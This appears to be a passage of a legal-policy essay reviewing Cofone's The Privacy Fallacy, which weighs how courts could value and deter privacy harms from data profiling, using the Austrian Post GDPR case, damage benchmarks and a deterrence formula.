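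UI sued Austrian Post over such a label, alleging "upset, loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure", according to Inside Privacy's *CJEU clarifies the GDPR's right to compensation*. Under Article 82, UI had to prove such effects. Under Cofone's approach, the privacy harm was arguably complete when the company produced the label for sale, even though it never passed it on. The book criticises *TransUnion v. Ramirez* for rejecting claims from people in much the same position. Because the labels were already illegal, the new rule would have helped UI only with proving damage.

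Cofone gives TikTok as an example of a harmless inference. The app can predict within minutes which videos a new user will enjoy. The user loses some privacy and the company makes money, but Cofone says "that's fine". The prediction gives users what they opened the app for.

Yet Zeide counts predictive analytics that increase online engagement among the book's straightforward cases of exploitation, and a good recommendation also increases engagement. The difference presumably depends on how the app uses the prediction. An app that detected that someone could not sleep and sent them more videos at three in the morning would be using information against them. A court could tell that app from an ordinary recommender, but many products fall between the two, and their makers could not be sure in advance how a court would classify them.

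Cofone answers the charge of vagueness by noting that courts already decide whether conduct was "reasonable" or "highly offensive". Zeide replies that his proposal would require more of judges, who would have to choose between values on which society disagrees. Schools, for example, monitor what students read and write to prevent suicide and violence, but the monitoring may also discourage students from exploring ideas. Zeide (2026), in *Recognizing Privacy Harm*, adds that a definition based on profit fits such protective surveillance badly. A public school makes no private gain, though the company that sells it the software does. Bulgaria's revenue agency also gained nothing when hackers stole its data. Cofone's rule would therefore have to supplement Article 82, which covers public bodies, rather than replace it.

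### What a privacy harm is worth

If privacy harm is separate from its consequences, a court cannot calculate damages for it by adding up lost wages or extra interest. *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 2* (Cofone, 2025) takes two methods for valuing such harm from existing law.

One approach treats privacy harm as an injury to dignity. A company that profits from people while ignoring the risks to them treats them merely as a means to its ends, and a court could award what it awards for other injuries to dignity. Cofone uses as a benchmark the awards of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears claims against states. The court awarded money for non-financial harm in about two thirds of the cases where it found a privacy violation. These awards averaged €16,000 per person.

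The other method measures the distress a reasonable person would have suffered, whatever the claimant felt. Cofone thinks this may suit most common law countries, and notes that some common law courts have awarded as much as $100,000 for emotional distress.

Applied to 2.2 million people, the number Austrian Post profiled, existing awards and settlements produce very different totals.

| Benchmark | Per person | For 2.2 million people |
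|---|---|---|
| Germany, loss of control | €100 | €220 million |
| Aetna settlement, basic payment | $500 | $1.1 billion |
| Feldkirch court, party affinity | €800 | €1.76 billion |
| British award to a model | £3,500 | £7.7 billion |
| European Court of Human Rights, average | €16,000 | €35.2 billion |

The last total is more than eleven years of the Austrian Post group's revenue at its 2026 rate. People who reach the European Court of Human Rights have normally been through their national courts first, so their cases are probably much more serious than an unwanted label. JD Supra similarly notes strong arguments against applying sums like the €50,000 award in the OLAF case to private companies.

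In a review titled *Ignacio Cofone, The Privacy Fallacy*, Pasquale (2025) asks how to value harm justly. One example is the American insurer Aetna, which sent letters in envelopes whose windows revealed that the recipients were taking HIV drugs. Aetna paid $17 million to settle the claims of about 12,000 people. Each was to get $500, and those who had suffered additional distress or financial loss could apply for up to $20,000. Pasquale considers this sensible for people whose letter nobody noticed, but too little for the worst cases. Another example is a British model who was awarded £3,500 after suing over photographs of her leaving a drug rehabilitation clinic. Pasquale doubts that this sum either made up for her anguish or deterred the press.

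Cofone replies to Pasquale that courts should follow national precedent. That gives a judge a starting point but no way to tell which precedents are comparable, and the highest figure in the table is 160 times the lowest. Fratini (2024), in *Nonmaterial Damages for GDPR Infringements After the Austria Post Judgment*, observes that the Court of Justice gave no concrete guidelines either. A flat sum with a higher tier for proven effects, as in the Aetna settlement, looks more practical than either of Cofone's methods used alone.

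Both methods also conflict with current EU law, which requires claimants to show that they actually suffered damage. A reasonable person's likely feelings are not evidence of what Marta felt. Cofone argues that the GDPR's fairness principle supports the dignity approach, but unfairness only establishes that a company infringed the regulation, and a claimant must prove more than that. Germany's rule on loss of control comes closest to Cofone's position, but it would make a hospital pay damages for carelessly leaking patient files, even though the hospital exploited nobody.

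A standard based on a hypothetical person can also work against claimants, as the Innsbruck appeal court's "average data protection aware person" did in the Austrian Post case. Surveys could give courts a better idea of what people mind. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) asked people what they expected to happen if AI inferred facts about them and used these in important decisions. Participants feared stereotyping, discrimination and manipulation from the use of demographic and personality data, although they did not consider such data especially private. This supports Cofone's focus on harm rather than secrecy, but it doesn't establish the harm's monetary value.

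Guggenberger (2024), in *Privacy Beyond Consent*, doubts that courts can ignore individual preferences. Nobody wants to lose an arm in a car accident, but people differ in what they want others to know about their sexuality. Marta keeps her party preference to herself, while a neighbour may wear a party badge every day. Cofone insists on an objective standard, which would also help group claims because everyone could receive the same amount. Under that standard, the neighbour would get €100 for a label that matches the badge. An exception for facts that people have clearly made public, like the one in Article 9, would mostly solve this without asking anyone about their feelings.

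### Fines alongside private claims

An authority can impose a fine without working out what each person suffered. Partly for this reason, Cofone (2025), in *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 1*, wants both public and private enforcement, with agencies acting against systemic practices and individuals claiming for their own harm. Cofone also supports bans on high-risk practices and checks before a technology is used, such as auditing facial recognition for racial bias. Where regulators could not have foreseen a harm, a company could be liable afterwards if it failed to minimise data or build privacy into its design.

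This trigger would change little in the EU. Data minimisation and data protection by design are already duties under the GDPR, so breaching them is an infringement under Article 82. In the interview, Cofone says that the principles of fairness and data protection by design are underused. If courts read fairness more broadly, fewer companies will be able to harm people without infringing the GDPR, and his rule will add less. The rule would still matter for proving damage and for harm from lawful processing, such as a careful but mistaken credit score.

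Kaminski (2024), in *Data Protection*, gives two further reasons for private claims. Lawsuits uncover information when regulators have become too close to the companies they supervise, and they let courts work out what broad standards mean. European experience supports this. *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*, for example, began with one customer's dispute over a phone contract. But Kaminski argues that who interprets and enforces a law matters as much as its content. Cofone praises the EU's AI Act for banning certain practices outright, while Kaminski is less impressed because the act gives individuals no right to sue and leaves much of its substance to standards bodies.

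Scott Skinner-Thompson, who reviewed the book for Jotwell in 2024, supports combining strict regulation with compensation but warns that it would take great political will. The EU has since withdrawn its much milder AI Liability Directive.

### Rival designs

In *Privacy Harms*, Citron and Solove (2022) make a similar complaint that American courts often dismiss privacy cases because they see no harm. Their solution is a list of physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Autonomy harms include manipulation, thwarted expectations and lack of control. The list gives judges more guidance than the word "exploitation". For example, Marta's extra interest is an economic harm, whatever the broker's motives were.

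Citron and Solove also argue that courts should not require harm when it is irrelevant to the purpose of the lawsuit. One unwanted email is trivial, but hundreds of companies sending them to millions of people do real damage, and public authorities can bring only a few cases a year. Some American statutes therefore set minimum damages, such as $100 for a wilful violation of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which rewards people who sue to enforce the law. The US Supreme Court weakened this approach in *Doe v. Chao*, when it refused to award the minimum under another statute without proof of actual damages. Minimum damages would also not help someone harmed by a lawful score, because they only help enforce existing rules.

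Others would make data holders fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests before their own, as doctors and lawyers must. Claudia Haupt, another participant in the symposium, suggested that such duties could reduce the reliance on consent, and Cofone accepts them as a form of liability. These duties suit companies that people entrust with their data, but not brokers that people have never heard of.

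The Martens Centre's *Handling Data Power While Improving Competitiveness* (2025) avoids that difficulty by basing a duty of loyalty on a company's power over data. The centre, which is the think tank of the European People's Party, proposes that the duty grow with the risk of the processing. Companies with great power over data would face strict duties and clear prohibitions, while the rest would face only proportionate requirements. A broker with a file on every adult could fall into the stricter group. But a credit agency cannot be loyal to both the lender who pays for an accurate score and the applicant who wants a good one. If loyalty to the applicant came first, the agency could never report a bad risk, and otherwise the duty would add little to the fairness that the GDPR already requires.

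### When an exploitative practice still pays

In *Pervasive Data Harms*, a chapter of the book, Cofone argues that liability would deter exploitation because companies would have to bear the risks they create for others. A practice remains profitable for a company as long as

gain > pF + qNsd

Here p is the chance of a fine, F is the size of the fine, q is the chance that a damages claim succeeds, N is the number of people affected, s is the share of them who claim, and d is the sum each claimant receives.

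If Austrian Post had to pay €100 to everyone who claimed over the party affinities, and 10% of the 2.2 million people did so, it would owe €22 million. Claims by about 6%, or 130,000 people, would equal the company's €13 million fine. These totals depend heavily on the assumed payment and share of people who claim.

| Chance of success | Share who claim | Sum each | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
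| 100% | 10% | €100 | €22 million |
| 50% | 10% | €100 | €11 million |
| 50% | 10% | €800 | €88 million |
| 100% | 0.09% (2,000 people) | €100 | €0.2 million |
| 50% | 100% (opt-out, nobody leaves) | €100 | €110 million |
| 5% | 100% (opt-out, nobody leaves) | €100 | €11 million |

The fourth row uses the number of people who registered with Cobin Claims. Their actual settlement was worth at most about a fifth of the fine. The last row assumes a practice that is hard to discover. With a 10% chance that anyone finds out and a 50% chance of winning after that, even a claim on behalf of everyone adds at most €11 million to the expected cost.

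Whether such sums deter a company depends on its profit. Suppose a practice earns €5 million and there is a 30% chance of a €13 million fine. The expected fine is €3.9 million, which leaves an expected profit of €1.1 million. If claims also have a 30% chance of success, the practice stops being profitable once about 1.7% of the people affected claim €100 each. That is roughly 37,000 people, 18 times as many as registered with Cobin Claims. Moderate participation in group claims could therefore make a practice like this unprofitable.

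Damages that only compensate cannot fully deter on their own. If the true harm is €100 per person, the total is €220 million, but if 10% of people claim and each claim has a 50% chance of success, the company expects to pay €11 million, or 5% of the harm it causes. An American legislature can make up the difference with higher fixed sums, which Article 82 doesn't allow. In the EU, fines would have to make up the remaining €209 million, well above the maximum fine for a group with Austrian Post's revenue. This is a good argument for Cofone's combination of fines and claims, but even that combination can fall short. If the true harm is €5 per person, the same claims and a likely fine are more than enough.

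Delay weakens deterrence further. A company that can earn 5% a year on its money needs to set aside only about €9 million today to pay €13 million in seven and a half years, the time Austrian Post's case took. An early ban instead cuts off the gain itself.

### Waiting for harm

Bietti (2024), in *Can Private Law Protect Privacy in Today's Economy?*, objects that liability comes too late. Claims are slow, expensive and decided case by case, which favours people who know how to use the courts. Making Google compensate people for tracking them also leaves it free to continue. Bietti would prefer bans, for instance on behavioural advertising, and an expert agency with the money and powers to investigate. Bietti accepts that deterrence is the best answer to this criticism, since companies might stop tracking people if liability made it expensive enough.

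Cofone replies that he wants rules before the harm as well as liability after it. That is a sufficient answer as long as the rules stay in place, but in the interview he also says that a liability rule would allow lawmakers to put less pressure on data collection. Trading that pressure for liability would be a bad way to constrain data brokers. The Austrian authority could ban the party affinities within five weeks because the company needed explicit consent and didn't have it, while the damages cases took years and paid about 2,000 people.

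Guggenberger gives similar evidence from the United States, where companies have withdrawn products and paid billions of dollars because of consent requirements for biometric data in Illinois and Texas. Real consent, like the conversation an anaesthetist has with a patient before surgery, takes too much work to obtain from millions of people. A strict consent requirement therefore limits what companies can do with data. Cofone's criticism of consent is mostly about the "I agree" button, so his position is closer to Guggenberger's than it first appears.

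Bietti also distrusts the judges who would have to apply Cofone's standards, because courts are not experts on technology, cannot easily see inside companies and tend to be conservative. Scassa (2026), in *Intrusion upon Seclusion, Gender, and the Privacy Fallacy*, adds that courts risk perpetuating discrimination unless privacy torts catch up with current data practices. Cofone concedes that giving power to courts could have "significant drawbacks" in some countries. Even within Europe, British judges took profiling far less seriously in the Experian case than Austrian judges did in the Austrian Post case. Kaminski answers that Europe's Court of Justice has a mandate to protect personal data under the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The court has used that mandate to interpret data protection law broadly, so Bietti's objection is stronger in the United States than in the EU.

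### Companies that can't pay and companies that stop too soon

The formula works only if companies pay what they owe. Clearview has ignored its European fines, and a judgment for damages would be no easier to collect from it. A small broker with €1 million in assets can lose no more than €1 million, so raising the sum per person from €100 to €16,000 would make no difference to it. Cofone's combination of fines and claims doesn't solve this, because both depend on reaching the same assets. His comparison with driving suggests compulsory insurance as a partial remedy. Motorists in the EU must carry liability insurance, so an injured cyclist gets paid even if the driver has no money. Brokers could face the same requirement, but insurers would first need to estimate roughly what a privacy harm costs, and a broker outside the EU might ignore this duty too.

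Liability can also stop useful work. Suppose a fraud check earns a credit agency €1 million and saves everyone else €10 million. If the agency sees a 1% chance that a court will call the check exploitative and award €100 to each of 2.2 million people, the expected cost is €2.2 million, more than the agency earns from it. The agency will drop the check, even though it has harmed nobody. Companies will make this calculation more often if the legal standard is vague.

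Cofone agrees that treating all processing as harmful would be bad law. He also argues that current rules burden careful companies unnecessarily, because even a company with safe practices may need a data protection officer and impact assessments. Liability would cost such a company less, provided that courts could reliably recognise safe practices. His scheme also caps damages. A €50 million cap would reduce the expected cost of the fraud check to €0.5 million, so the agency would keep the check. But if a clearly exploitative practice had a 50% chance of losing an opt-out claim, the same cap would reduce its expected cost from €110 million to €25 million. A safe harbour for specific uses such as fraud checks would be better than a cap, because it would not also protect the worst practices.

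### What claimants would still have to prove

*Pervasive Data Harms* argues that a focus on harm would overcome the current "causation quagmires". This is largely right for privacy harm. If the wrong is producing a label about Marta for profit, she doesn't have to show that the label led to anything. In the example of five brokers holding the same record, she could claim for privacy harm against each without knowing which of them the fraudster used.

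She still could not recover the €5,000 she lost to the fraud, and she could recover the €1,500 in extra interest only if she proved that the bank refused her because of the "likely unemployed" label. Both are consequential harms, and to recover them she would still need disclosure of the companies' files or a presumption of causation.

To show under Cofone's provision that a broker profited from exposing people to "known" harms, a claimant needs evidence of what its managers knew, perhaps from internal emails or complaints by earlier victims. An ordinary Article 82 claim doesn't require this because fault is presumed. Legislators could avoid this problem by basing the test on what a careful company should have known.

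It may also be unclear which company did the exploiting. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) argues that privacy harm in AI systems can arise at several points. A model may memorise personal data during training, someone may later extract them, and an inference may hurt a person without reproducing any record. In Marta's case, the app company sold her location data, the broker calculated the label and the bank used it against her. All three profited, but the app company may not have known that anyone would use the data to guess who had lost a job.

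People also have to discover the harm before they can claim for it. Kim (2026), in *Incognito Consumer Harm*, describes wrongdoing that companies design so that most victims won't notice it, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that secretly records video in people's homes. Victims who don't notice the harm don't complain or hire lawyers, so discovery depends largely on leaks, hacks and whistleblowers. Kim therefore wants reforms to begin with detection. Zeide adds cases where there is nothing to notice, like the hidden job advertisement. Cofone's rule would entitle the person who never saw the advertisement to compensation, but they would have no reason to claim it.
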